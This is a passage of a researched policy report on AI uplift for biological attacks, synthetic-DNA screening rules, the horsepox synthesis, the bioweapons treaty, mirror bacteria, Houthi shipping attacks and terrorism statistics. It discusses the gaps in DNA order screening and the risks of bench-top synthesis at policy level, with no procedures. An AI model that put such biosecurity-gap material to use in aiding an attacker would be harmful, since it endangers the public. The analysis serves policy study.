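A better trial would use current models and compare novices and trained biologists, each with and without AI. Each group would carry out a whole project with a harmless virus, including choosing and obtaining materials. If novices with AI succeeded about as often as trained biologists without it, while novices with only the internet rarely did, AI would have given untrained people an ability that only experts had before. If the trained biologists gained much more from AI than the novices did, the sceptics would be right, at least about those models.

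Such a trial would need many more people than Active Site recruited. By the usual formula, it would need about 320 novices in each group, or more than 600 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%. Any trained biologists would be additional. Researchers would need fewer people if the effect were larger or the tasks were easier, but they would learn less about a real attack from easier tasks.

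Even a clear result with a harmless virus would leave gaps, because a dangerous virus may be harder to work with. Hindustan Times reports that no public experiment has shown whether AI helps people make a real pathogen or sustain production long enough to build a weapon. Making the components of a biological weapon to find out would probably breach the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. In 2025 a Microsoft team designed 76,000 altered DNA sequences to test the screening of DNA orders, but it did not make any of them, after a warning that doing so might look like weapons development. Governments would probably have to agree on which tests the treaty allows.

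Trials also take so long that the models they test are outdated by the time the results appear. In the six months Active Site took to publish its results, companies released four leading models with better biological abilities. A developer could withhold a model that showed a large jump in such abilities until researchers had measured its uplift. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos in the spring of 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities. But users whom one company turns away may go to a competitor, as the platform for life scientists did.

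## Controls on the sale of synthetic DNA

Most of the agreements described so far followed an attack. Nobody is known to have used mail-order DNA as a weapon, so the rules on selling it test whether governments and firms can act on a warning alone.

DNA carries the genetic instructions of living things and many viruses. A laboratory that needs a particular stretch of DNA can send the sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and mails it. Researchers use this service to develop vaccines, medicines and crops. Somebody could also try to order the parts of a dangerous virus, because scientists have published the sequences of many of them.

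### The horsepox synthesis

In 2016 David Evans and Ryan Noyce, two virologists at the University of Alberta, made infectious horsepox virus from DNA that a commercial firm supplied. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox that scientists believed was extinct. According to KPBS (2018), the DNA cost about $100,000 and Tonix Pharmaceuticals funded the work. According to Live Science's *People Could Make Smallpox from Scratch in a Lab, Scientists Warn*, the work took six months. It became public in July 2017.

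Horsepox does not harm people, but smallpox killed some 300 million in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. Since then, governments have controlled smallpox by keeping the known stocks at one site in the United States and one in Russia. Guarding these stocks is not enough if a laboratory can make the virus from a published sequence. "If it's possible with horsepox, it's possible with smallpox," the German virologist Gerd Sutter told *Science*, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* (2020). Evans and others had argued, for the same reason, that destroying the official stocks would not conclusively get rid of the disease.

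The synthesis supports the capability claim in that it took few people and little money. Two people did the work for a tiny fraction of what Aum Shinrikyo spent on its chemical plant. It is much weaker evidence that little skill is needed, because Evans was a professor of medical microbiology with a university laboratory, and he told reporters that the work "isn't trivially easy". The laboratory trial in Massachusetts suggests that the AI models of 2025 could not substitute for that kind of training.

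Evans also doubted that anyone could repeat the work with smallpox, because laws restrict access to its genes. "You'd probably get a call from the FBI if you tried," he said, according to The Spokesman-Review.

No such barrier applied to horsepox, and the team broke no rules. Seth Lederman of Tonix said the company had followed all applicable Canadian regulations but had perhaps spent little time considering the implications, because success seemed so unlikely. The company hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, but Koblentz, in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found the scientific case for one weak and the business case weaker. A private firm thus made a decision that affected every country's protection against smallpox, and no government had to approve it on those grounds.

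### How screening works

Before filling an order, a supplier that screens compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. If the sequence raises a concern, staff try to find out what the customer wants it for and whether the customer's institution is genuine. They then fill, delay or refuse the order. Good suppliers also keep records so that investigators can later trace a suspicious piece of DNA to its buyer.

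The sale of DNA is a chokepoint, meaning a step that most would-be attackers must pass through and that few suppliers control. A design on a computer can't harm anyone until somebody makes the physical molecule. Custom DNA is easier to control than the batteries and glass in Bostrom's thought experiment, which the government could never fully confiscate, because it comes from about 700 known suppliers and the largest do most of the business.

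Private firms built the system for screening DNA orders before governments required it. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace it to 2002, when scientists synthesised poliovirus, and describe what followed as a series of reactive steps. In 2006 a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequate checks. Leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common way to screen, and the American government issued its first voluntary guidance a year later. Demonstrations by scientists and others, in which nobody died, prompted these steps.

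### How much of the market screens

ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that firms with roughly 80% of the world's synthesis capacity screen voluntarily. But *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers, under 10%, have screening that outsiders can identify from public information.

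Both figures can be right, since a few large firms make most of the DNA and some small ones may screen without advertising it. The share of capacity indicates how many ordinary orders are screened, but the share of suppliers matters more for a determined attacker, who needs only one willing seller in any country that ships abroad. This is a weakest-link problem like the one in the calculation for 193 states, except that there are several times as many suppliers as states.

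Competition discourages screening, which costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack complains that suppliers who skip screening may win the order instead. He runs a DNA company, Ansa Biotechnologies, and wants the government to regulate his industry. Large firms also have a commercial reason to want regulation, because they can bear the cost of compliance more easily than small rivals. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, support binding rules but warn that badly designed ones could entrench established firms.

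Partial screening is still useful because an attacker may not know which suppliers check their orders, and a wrong guess could bring the police. The same fear kept Aum's leaders away from legitimate suppliers of bacteria. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, therefore want governments and companies to preserve some uncertainty about which suppliers might let an order through. They aim for more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030. If exactly 80% of today's suppliers did so, about 140 still would not.

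Bench-top synthesisers could remove the supplier, because they make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. No company sees the order unless the machine is designed to send it for approval. ChinaTalk notes that these machines are not yet "magic pathogen printers", and large suppliers can still make DNA more cheaply and in longer strands. If that advantage shrinks, regulators will have to control the sale and software of thousands of machines as well as the conduct of several hundred firms.

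### The rules in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and bench-top synthesis machines from certified suppliers. Certified suppliers must screen orders with approved software, verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the software and the suppliers. Suppliers previously vouched for themselves.

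An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from further funding for up to five years. New bench-top machines must block any job that an approved screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under set conditions. The rules leave a gap for machines already in laboratories. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange these machines but does not require it, according to Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, cited in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy.

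The larger gap is that companies, individuals and privately funded laboratories may still buy from any supplier. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A small group planning an attack would be unlikely to apply for a federal grant, so the policy would affect it only if suppliers decided to screen everyone. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may well do so, but those with only private customers have little reason to.

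| Jurisdiction | Position in late 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
| United Kingdom | Government guidance from 2024 | Nobody |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act | Nobody yet, but it would bind all suppliers in the EU market |
| China | No national screening rule | Nobody, though large firms screen voluntarily |

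British ministers are considering a law that would make DNA suppliers check that their customers are legitimate and report warning signs. One option is to amend existing legislation, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. The article adds that British rules would have limited effect unless other centres of DNA synthesis act too.

The European Commission proposed its Biotech Act in December 2025. It would require screening, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, and cover bench-top DNA synthesis machines. Health ministers first debated it on 16 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027.

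Screening is a small part of a long bill about medicines and industrial competitiveness, and most of the disputes are about other issues. OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026) reports that when a committee of Austria's upper house discussed the bill in October, members worried about red tape, laboratory-grown meat and the transfer of powers from Austria's regions to Brussels. New Zealand's screening rules have stalled because they are part of a bill that also covers genetically modified organisms.

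China has about 34% of the world's synthetic DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk. It regulates dangerous microbes mainly through lists that set conditions for storing, moving and using them. Wang, Sun and Zhang (2025), in *Mechanisms and applications of gene synthesis screening*, argue that this approach is becoming inadequate for gene synthesis, because laboratories can now make organisms that fit no existing category. Two of the largest Chinese suppliers, BGI and GenScript, belong to the international consortium and have agreed to its screening standards.

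American rules may affect some foreign suppliers without a treaty. Buyers in the United States make 30–40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and foreign companies that want their business have to meet American conditions. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that rules for the whole American market could reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders. The November policy will cover fewer orders because it leaves out private buyers. American rules also cannot influence a supplier that does not want American customers.

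### The AI companies' letter

On 4 June 2026 the heads of several competing AI companies published an open letter to American legislators. The signatories listed in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. Executives of DNA companies also signed, as did Richard Danzig, who led the study of Aum, and Sayash Kapoor, a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI.

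The signatories asked Congress to make screening mandatory for synthetic DNA and RNA and for the equipment that makes them. Suppliers would have to check sequences and customers, and keep records that investigators could use to trace a threat that screening missed. The signatories wanted Congress to act in its current session, and suggested that states consider their own rules based on existing federal and industry guidelines.

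The signatories argued cautiously for urgency, calling the evidence on present-day danger "genuinely mixed" but suggesting that AI might help attackers overcome the lack of knowledge that had stopped most of them. They added that the case for screening did not depend on any particular view of AI, which made it easier for people who disagree about AI to sign.

The AI companies asked for rules that would put the burden of screening on DNA suppliers. Their letter proposed no new duties for AI developers, although Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes the danger as one that the companies' technology has helped create. Several suppliers asked for the same rules, which suggests that the AI companies were not just trying to shift responsibility. Screening would also help against attackers who use open-weight models.

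Two bipartisan bills were already before Congress or followed soon after. The Senate version would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by all gene synthesis providers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. In mid-November, NTI was still urging Congress to combine the two bills and pass the result early in its next term, which begins in January 2027. By then the White House had issued its new policy, which President Trump had ordered in May 2025, more than a year before the letter. The policy was due within 90 days but arrived 15 months late.

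### The Biological Weapons Convention

States have had a treaty against biological weapons for much longer. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids members to develop, make or stockpile such weapons and requires them to prevent anyone on their territory from doing so. Nearly 190 states have joined, but unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which included the anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk.

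In 1995 the members began negotiating a protocol to verify compliance. By the spring of 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits from international staff, and allow investigations when another member accused them of cheating.

The United States rejected the draft protocol on 25 July 2001 and said no changes would make it acceptable. Its officials argued that inspectors would not catch a determined cheat, because the equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons. They also feared that visits would expose American biodefence research and drug companies' trade secrets. Supporters, including most European governments, replied that imperfect inspections would still make cheating riskier and more expensive. Iran and some other members were also an obstacle, because they wanted the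 protocol to loosen Western export controls on biological equipment.

The protocol failed because the United States rejected it to protect its own secrets and companies, not because of the power of small groups. It was meant to catch governments. The anthrax letters began eight weeks after the rejection and did not change the American position. In December 2001, two months after the first death, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the treaty's review conference adjourned for a year. Fear of private attackers led instead to Resolution 1540. Under it, each state polices its own people, and no international inspectors visit its laboratories.

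The members returned to the subject in December 2022 and set up a working group on strengthening the treaty, with verification among its topics. They asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, and otherwise before the next review conference, due by 2027. The group works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In December 2024 it failed to agree even on less controversial steps, such as a body to review new science and a fund to help poorer members. It missed the 2025 target, so as of 2026 its remaining deadline is the review conference.

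President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Better analysis might help spot suspicious activity, but it cannot settle the 2001 dispute over what governments and companies will let outsiders see.

### Small groups or interests?

DNA screening has made more progress than verification partly because a state can require its companies to check their customers without opening a military laboratory to foreigners. ChinaTalk distinguishes agreements that work only if both sides keep their promises from measures that each country would want anyway. Arms control is the first kind, because a government that disarms while its rival cheats ends up weaker. Screening is the second kind. China would gain from screening its own DNA suppliers even if the United States did not, since an epidemic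 that began in China would strike China first.

The 2002 poliovirus synthesis showed the danger, but 24 years later no major power requires all its suppliers to screen. The delay has mostly ordinary causes: the cost to companies, slow legislatures, a change of president, and unrelated disputes over European powers and modified crops. NIST may also lack the money for its new duties. Rivalry between the United States and China contributes too. Mehta and Hopkins describe how mistrust between the two countries discourages sharing information about suspicious customers, and how the discovery of an illegal laboratory near Las Vegas, run by Chinese nationals, led to calls for tighter measures against Chinese suppliers.

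Synthetic DNA gives some support to the claim that small groups make global governance harder, because they raise the standard that the rules have to meet. Checking 80% of the world's DNA synthesis capacity would be a great success if the aim were only to monitor large industrial buyers. The technology makes incomplete cooperation less valuable, though it did not create the disagreements that keep cooperation incomplete. Fear of what small groups could do also persuaded rival AI companies, DNA suppliers and politicians of both American parties to ask for common rules before anyone had died.

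### Mirror life

Scientists have tried to act even earlier on mirror life. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed components and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, but chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins and pieces of DNA.

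In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, one built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack it either. If it could find enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists thought building one would take at least a decade and a great deal of money. They called for a halt to research aimed at making one, and asked funders not to fund it, unless strong evidence emerged that mirror life would be safe.

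Several authors had reasons to want the research to continue. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but gave the project up. Meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025 continued the discussion, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. These are recommendations and personal commitments, and no treaty forbids the work.

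The conditions for agreement were unusually good. Few laboratories have the skills to make mirror bacteria, no company sells a product that depends on them, and an army that released them could not protect its own country from them. If the warning is right, every government has reason to fear these bacteria. Some scientists dispute how likely they are to survive outside a laboratory, but nobody stands to lose a business or a weapon over that question.

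It is harder to agree on where research should stop. Mirror-image molecules may make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and they cannot reproduce on their own. Some chemists want to build a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, because it could produce these molecules much more efficiently. But a mirror ribosome would also be a large step towards a mirror cell, and a halt that included it would mean giving up a tool these chemists already want.

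## The Houthi attacks on Red Sea shipping since 2023

The Houthis, an Islamist movement from northern Yemen, are not a small group. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2024) cites estimates of 30,000 fighters in 2015 and 350,000 in 2024, though the panel could not verify the later figure. They hold the capital, Sana'a, and much of the north-west, including most of Yemen's Red Sea coast. They collect taxes there, mint coins and run the telephone network. Iran supplies them with weapons, training, advisers and money.

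Their attacks on merchant ships therefore provide little direct evidence of what a few people can do. But they help show whether cheap drones and missiles let a poor movement do harm that once took a navy, and whether a state sponsor stops governments from acting together, as Jenkins predicted in 1975.

### Attacks and diverted ships

Ships sailing from Asia to Europe enter the Red Sea through the Bab el-Mandeb strait and leave it through the Suez Canal. The canal normally handles about 15% of world trade and nearly a third of container shipping, according to the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025).

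On 19 November 2023, Houthi commandos landed by helicopter on a moving ship, the *Galaxy Leader*, and seized it. The Houthis held its 25 crew members for fourteen months. They said they were acting against Israel because of its war in Gaza, but they also hit ships with no clear link to Israel. The UN panel counted at least 134 attacks by the end of July 2024, including some on warships, and its next report added at least 25 over the following year. The Houthis sank four ships and killed at least eight seafarers.

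In December 2023, container lines began sending their ships around southern Africa, which adds about two weeks to a voyage. From February 2024 to mid-2026, container capacity through the Suez Canal averaged 11% of its 2023 level, according to MarineLink's *Suez Canal Container Ship Transits Rebound* (2026). The average cost of shipping a container rose from $1,660 in 2023 to nearly $6,000 in 2024.

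That increase overstates the lasting damage, partly because rates in 2023 were at a seven-year low, as Black notes in *The maritime shipping industry is finally returning to normal*. Spot rates from the Far East to northern Europe fell 30% in the year to January 2026, according to FreightWaves' *Asia-US shippers could see lower rates from Red Sea return*, although most container ships were still avoiding the canal. The detour tied up 6–8% of the world's container capacity, but shipyards were delivering new vessels faster than demand was growing.

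Egypt, which owns the Suez Canal, could not adapt in the same way. Its president put the lost revenue at about $800 million a month, which would be $9.6 billion a year, nearly all of the $10 billion the canal used to earn. An estimate of $7 billion for 2024 fits the fall in traffic better.

Most of the economic harm came from shipping companies' decisions to avoid the Red Sea, which were reasonable but outlasted the attacks. The Houthis attacked their last ship of that campaign on 29 September 2025, shortly before a ceasefire in Gaza. A hundred days later, Suez Canal traffic was still 60% below its 2023 level (Schuler 2026, *Suez Canal Traffic Stalls at 60% Below Normal*). The cost of war-damage insurance had by then fallen from 0.5% of a ship's value to about 0.2%, which is still $200,000 for a ship worth $100 million.

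### Cheap weapons and costly defence

A one-way attack drone, which explodes on impact, costs between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of dollars. The US Navy has shot down many of them with missiles that cost about $2 million each. If a drone costs $20,000, the defender spends a hundred times as much as the attacker. By mid-2024, American and British forces had intercepted or destroyed more than 800 Houthi missiles, drones and other weapons. Using one $2 million missile against each would have cost more than $1.6 billion, not counting the ships and aircraft.

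The ratio of missile cost to drone cost can mislead, because a missile that saves a $2 billion destroyer and its crew is good value. Guns can also stop some drones much more cheaply than missiles can. The more serious problem for a navy is running out of interceptors, which take far longer to make than simple drones.

Many Houthi weapons were neither cheap nor reliable. Israel told the UN panel that the Houthis fired 101 ballistic missiles at it between September 2024 and early July 2025. Israel intercepted 57, another 38 failed, and only four struck. But one of the four landed at Israel's main international airport and halted air traffic, so even missiles that rarely hit could cause disruption.

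Bombing the launch sites did not solve the problem either. American-led forces struck Houthi targets more than 800 times between March and May 2025. The United States estimated that missile launches fell sharply, but military experts from several countries told the panel that the strikes had done limited damage to the Houthis' capabilities.

### What Iran supplied

The UN panel concluded in 2024 that the Houthis could not develop and produce complex weapons, such as anti-ship missiles and one-way attack drones, without foreign support. It found that 53 kinds of Houthi equipment closely resembled Iranian models. In early 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guards trained 200 Houthi fighters at a naval college on the Caspian Sea.

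The Houthis probably also had outside help finding ships. About a third of the attacks up to July 2024 were in the Gulf of Aden, beyond the range of Houthi radar, where many ships had switched off the transponders that broadcast their positions.

The Houthis got the rest through ordinary trade. The Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains* describes how contractors and smugglers bring in parts from many countries for the Houthis to assemble. In November 2024 Yemeni officials searched a container from China whose papers listed school supplies, and found ten receivers for ships' position signals. The Houthis have also learned to make some weapons themselves, and air strikes cannot easily destroy that knowledge.

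A UN embargo bans supplying arms to the Houthis, but governments have enforced it poorly. In both 2024 and 2025, the UN panel monitoring the embargo finished its work with more than 60% of its letters to governments and companies still unanswered. The panel also wrote its 2025 report without an arms expert, because the UN had not yet appointed one.

Iran supported the Houthis but did not fully control them. A Houthi official said in 2023 that the movement's own leaders had decided to seize the *Galaxy Leader*. The 2026 war was a better test of the movement's independence.

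### The war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran, the Houthis' sponsor, on 28 February 2026. Although Iran was fighting for its survival, the Houthis waited a month before joining in, with two missile launches at Israel that Hürriyet Daily News reported in *Houthis enters monthlong war as global shipping under threat* (2026). They had still largely stayed out of the war on 8 June, when they announced a ban on Israeli ships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Houthis threaten to widen Iran war by blocking Israeli shipping* (2026).

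The Houthis escalated after their own quarrel with Saudi Arabia flared up, declaring an embargo on Saudi shipping on 20 July in response to what they called a Saudi blockade of Yemen. The threat was unusually serious because Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and exporters were loading Gulf oil at Red Sea ports instead. The Houthis attacked Saudi tankers that week, while oil was trading above $100 a barrel, according to the Associated Press's *Yemen's Houthis attack Saudi tankers in the Red Sea* (2026).

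Human Rights Watch's *Yemen* (2026) reports that by 24 August the Houthis had claimed attacks on at least nine vessels, and that officials or the ships' operators and crews had confirmed four of them. An attack on a small cargo ship, the *Tihamah*, killed four crew members and two rescuers, according to Yemeni authorities cited in Reuters' *Four crew, two rescuers killed in Red Sea attack* (2026).

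In mid-November, Yemeni government forces withdrew from the shore of the Bab el-Mandeb to defend Aden, and the Houthis occupied the shore and Perim, an island in the strait. Il Nautilus' *Gli Houthi riconquistano le posizioni sullo Stretto di Bab el Mandeb* (2026) points out that they can now stop ships with armed boats and save their drones and missiles. A group that is close to its targets can use less advanced weapons.

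Yet the big container lines have been returning to Suez. The Houthis say all ships except Saudi ones may pass safely. In November 1,550 ships crossed the canal, a third more than a year earlier, according to Mereja's *Shipping lines return to Suez*. That is about 52 a day, but satellite tracking showed only 25 a day passing through the Bab el-Mandeb late in the month, down from 75 before the attacks. Some ships may have switched off their transponders, but many of those using the canal must have been sailing only to or from Red Sea ports. The recovery at Suez therefore makes the southern Red Sea look safer than it is.

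### Resolutions and naval missions

On 10 January 2024 the UN Security Council demanded that the Houthis stop attacking merchant ships. Eleven members voted in favour and none against, while Algeria, China, Mozambique and Russia abstained. The resolution took note of states' right to defend their vessels. Russia's amendments to remove that wording and add a mention of Gaza failed, according to the United Nations' *Adopting Resolution 2722 (2024) by Recorded Vote* (2024). Two days later the United States and Britain began bombing Houthi targets. Ever since, China has complained that the Council never authorised the use of force.

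On the Red Sea, the Security Council could agree only on a demand that the attacks stop and a monthly report, far less than it agreed on in Resolution 1373. China and Russia abstained again when the Council renewed the reporting requirement in January and July 2026. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Secretary-General's Reporting Mandate on Houthi Attacks in Red Sea* (2026), the American delegate accused Chinese companies in July of helping to arm the Houthis, which China denied. Russia saw no value in the report because it knew of no attacks on merchant ships since September 2025. The Houthis declared their embargo on Saudi Arabia within about a week of the July renewal.

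Navies also worked in separate groups. The United States formed a coalition in December 2023 to protect shipping. In February 2024 the European Union launched Aspides, a mission that escorts ships but takes no part in strikes on Yemen, as Arab News reports. In July 2026 fourteen states, led by Saudi Arabia, formed a third group. Many governments responded to the threat by sending warships or supporting those that did, but they did not agree on whether to bomb the Houthis.

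### Separate deals

In March 2024 the Houthis promised China and Russia that their ships could pass safely. In return, the two countries might support the Houthis politically at the Security Council, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Law's *Yemen’s Houthis Tell China, Russia Their Ships Won’t Be Targeted* (2024). The Houthis' chief negotiator confirmed the promise, but not the possible support, to Ghobari and Alashray (2024) in *Houthis Promise Safe Passage for Chinese and Russian Ships*.

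Sources told the UN panel that a few shipping agencies were paying the Houthis for safe passage, and that the Houthis earned about $180 million a month this way. The panel could not verify the claim, and maritime security experts doubted it, according to DW's *Are Houthis blackmailing shipping companies for millions?* (2024). Only about 30 ships a day were using the strait, so each would have had to pay $200,000 to reach that total. If only a few agencies paid, the sum looks much too high.

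The United States made the clearest deal. On 6 May 2025, after Oman mediated, it agreed to stop attacking the Houthis, and they agreed to stop attacking American ships. The UN panel reports that the deal also covered Britain. It did not cover Israel or ships linked to Israel. Two months later the Houthis sank two Greek-managed cargo ships, the *Magic Seas* and the *Eternity C*, but the United States did not resume its bombing. Both ships had recent business ties to Israel, according to a naval information centre cited in The Media Line's *Houthi Sea Drones Sink 2 Cargo Ships, Shatter Red Sea Truce*.

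Such offers can break up a coalition even when all its members would gain by staying together. Suppose the attacks cost each of ten states $1 billion a year, and a joint campaign costing $4 billion a year would end them. If all ten share the cost equally, each pays $400 million and comes out ahead. But if the Houthis exempt seven states from attack and those seven stop contributing, the other three would each have to pay about $1.33 billion. That is more than the attacks cost them, so they would do better to seek exemptions too. This invented example assumes that force would work and that the Houthis keep their promises.

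Guided missiles and public ship-tracking data make these offers possible because they let an attacker choose its targets, whereas a minefield threatens every ship. This ability to choose supports the governance claim more directly than the cost of interceptors does. But ships are hard to sort by country, since a ship's owner, flag, manager and cargo may all come from different ones. The Houthis hit at least one ship carrying Russian oil, as Bloomberg notes in *Houthis tell China and Russia their ships won't be targeted*.

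### Did rivalry come first?

On another reading, the Houthis only exploited existing divisions. China and Russia abstained in January 2024, two months before anyone reported a promise of safe passage. They cited the war in Gaza and distrust of American military action, reasons that had little to do with their own ships. They were still abstaining in January 2026, when more than three months without an attack had reduced their need for Houthi goodwill. Private talks could have begun before the first vote, but the two countries' general opposition to American policy is enough to explain that abstention.

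The response to Somali piracy supports this reading. In 2008 the Security Council unanimously allowed foreign navies to pursue pirates into Somali waters, and American, European, Chinese and Russian warships patrolled the area. The pirates had no state sponsor and took no side in a war that divided the great powers. They also attacked ships regardless of nationality, so no government could hope that its ships would be spared.

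Rivalry therefore explains the Council votes better than the separate deals do. But rivalry does not explain the truce of May 2025, in which the strongest member of the coalition secured safety for its own ships but not for its partners'. Iran also obstructed cooperation in a slightly different way than Jenkins expected. It kept supplying the Houthis with weapons, but it had no seat on the Council and could not block a resolution.

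### Without a coast or a sponsor

A small group with a few drones and a boat could probably damage a merchant ship, and might raise insurance premiums for some weeks. But the first Houthi attacks, in late 2023, had little immediate effect on traffic through the Suez Canal, according to Schuler. Ships turned away when the attacks continued.

To keep ships away for two years, the Houthis needed to control territory, which gave them launch sites along a coast, stores to replace what air strikes destroyed, and enough fighters to prevent anyone from landing and taking the sites. The longer-range attacks also depended on Iranian designs, parts and training. Cheap technology alone could have caused only a small part of the disruption, but it made sponsorship more worthwhile for Iran, which could help close a major trade route without sending a fleet.

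The Houthis may now be passing these abilities on to smaller groups. The UN panel reported in 2024 that the Houthis had agreed to give al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch four drones. A year later it reported that the Houthis had trained members of al-Shabaab, a Somali jihadist group, to make bombs and adapt drones. Al-Shabaab could use drones for surveillance and was trying to learn to attack with them.

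## Counts of attacks and deaths, and whether AI is changing them

Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda and the Houthis became famous because they did unusual things, so judging how often attackers cause great harm also requires counting the thousands of attacks that few people remember. The best-known count is the University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database, which holds more than 200,000 attacks since 1970, according to Our World in Data's *Terrorism deaths* (2023). Knoema's *Global Terrorism Map and Trends* puts the database's death toll for 1970 through 2014 at more than 310,000, with over half of those deaths since 2000.

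### The peak and the decline

Terrorism peaked in 2014, with nearly 17,000 attacks and more than 44,000 deaths. By 2019 both figures had fallen by about half, according to *Global Terrorism Overview* (2020) from START, the research consortium that maintains the Global Terrorism Database. START lost its funding partway through collecting the data for 2021, so the record ends before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and cannot show whether chatbots have changed the number of attacks or deaths.

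The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) covers the years since, but it uses a different database, which begins in 2007. In that database, deaths peaked in 2015 and were lowest in 2025.

| Source | Year | Attacks | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| START | 2014 | nearly 17,000 | over 44,000 |
| START | 2019 | about 8,500 | about 20,300 |
| Institute for Economics & Peace | 2015 | – | 10,882 |
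| Institute for Economics & Peace | 2025 | 2,944 | 5,582 |

The two series should not be joined. Deaths appear to fall by more than 70% between START's total for 2019 and the institute's for 2025, but much of that fall comes from changing databases. START includes attackers who die, for example, and they made up over a quarter of its deaths in 2019. Even counts by the same researchers can differ. The US State Department's *Country Reports on Terrorism 2014* used START's data and gave 32,727 deaths for that year, about a quarter below START's later figure.

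Deaths fell by 28% in 2025, but a single year's fall doesn't establish a trend. In the previous edition of the index, the number of countries with an attack had risen from 58 to 66, according to Vision of Humanity's *Terrorism spreads as lone wolf attacks dominate the West*. A fall in attacks also doesn't always mean that the attackers are weaker. According to the Institute for Economics & Peace, jihadists in sub-Saharan Africa are attacking civilians less because they want to win support in territory they have recently captured.

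### War zones and lone attackers

Only 1% of terrorism deaths worldwide in 2025 occurred outside countries affected by conflict. Just under 70% occurred in Pakistan, Burkina Faso, Nigeria, Niger and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Four organisations, the Islamic State, JNIM in the Sahel, the Pakistani Taliban and al-Shabaab, killed 70% of the victims. Each has thousands of fighters, so most terrorism deaths are weak evidence of what a small group can do.

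Terrorism has also shifted between regions. Since 2007, deaths have fallen by 99% in Iraq and 95% in Afghanistan, while the Sahel's share of all deaths has grown from under 1% to more than half. Phones, drones and explosives became easier to get in all these places, so cheaper technology cannot explain why terrorism collapsed in some and spread in others. The course of local wars explains much more, as the breakdown of state control did in Russia after 1905.

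In the West, by contrast, people acting alone carried out 93% of fatal terrorist attacks over the past five years. But terrorists killed only 57 people there in 2025, about 1% of the world total, even after a 280% increase from the year before.

Worldwide, START attributed 59 attacks in 2019 to identified people with no known group, down from a peak of 102 in 2017. The 2019 attacks killed 98 victims. That is less than 1% of both attacks and victims, though the true share may be higher because no perpetrator was reported for a third of all attacks. Unaffiliated attackers killed about 1.7 victims per attack, almost exactly the average for all terrorist attacks that year, but with so few attacks, a single massacre could change that figure considerably.

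Terrorists still mostly use guns and bombs, which accounted for over 80% of attacks in the last decade, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief from CSIS, a Washington research institute. START found that attacks involving firearms killed 95% of the 286 victims of terrorism in the United States between 2015 and 2019.

### What the counts leave out

The Global Terrorism Database excludes crime for profit and terrorism by states, so the Conti gang's attack on Costa Rica does not belong in it. A count of deaths would also not reflect the theft of tax records, as in the Mexican breach. These data are therefore of little use for testing whether AI has strengthened hackers.

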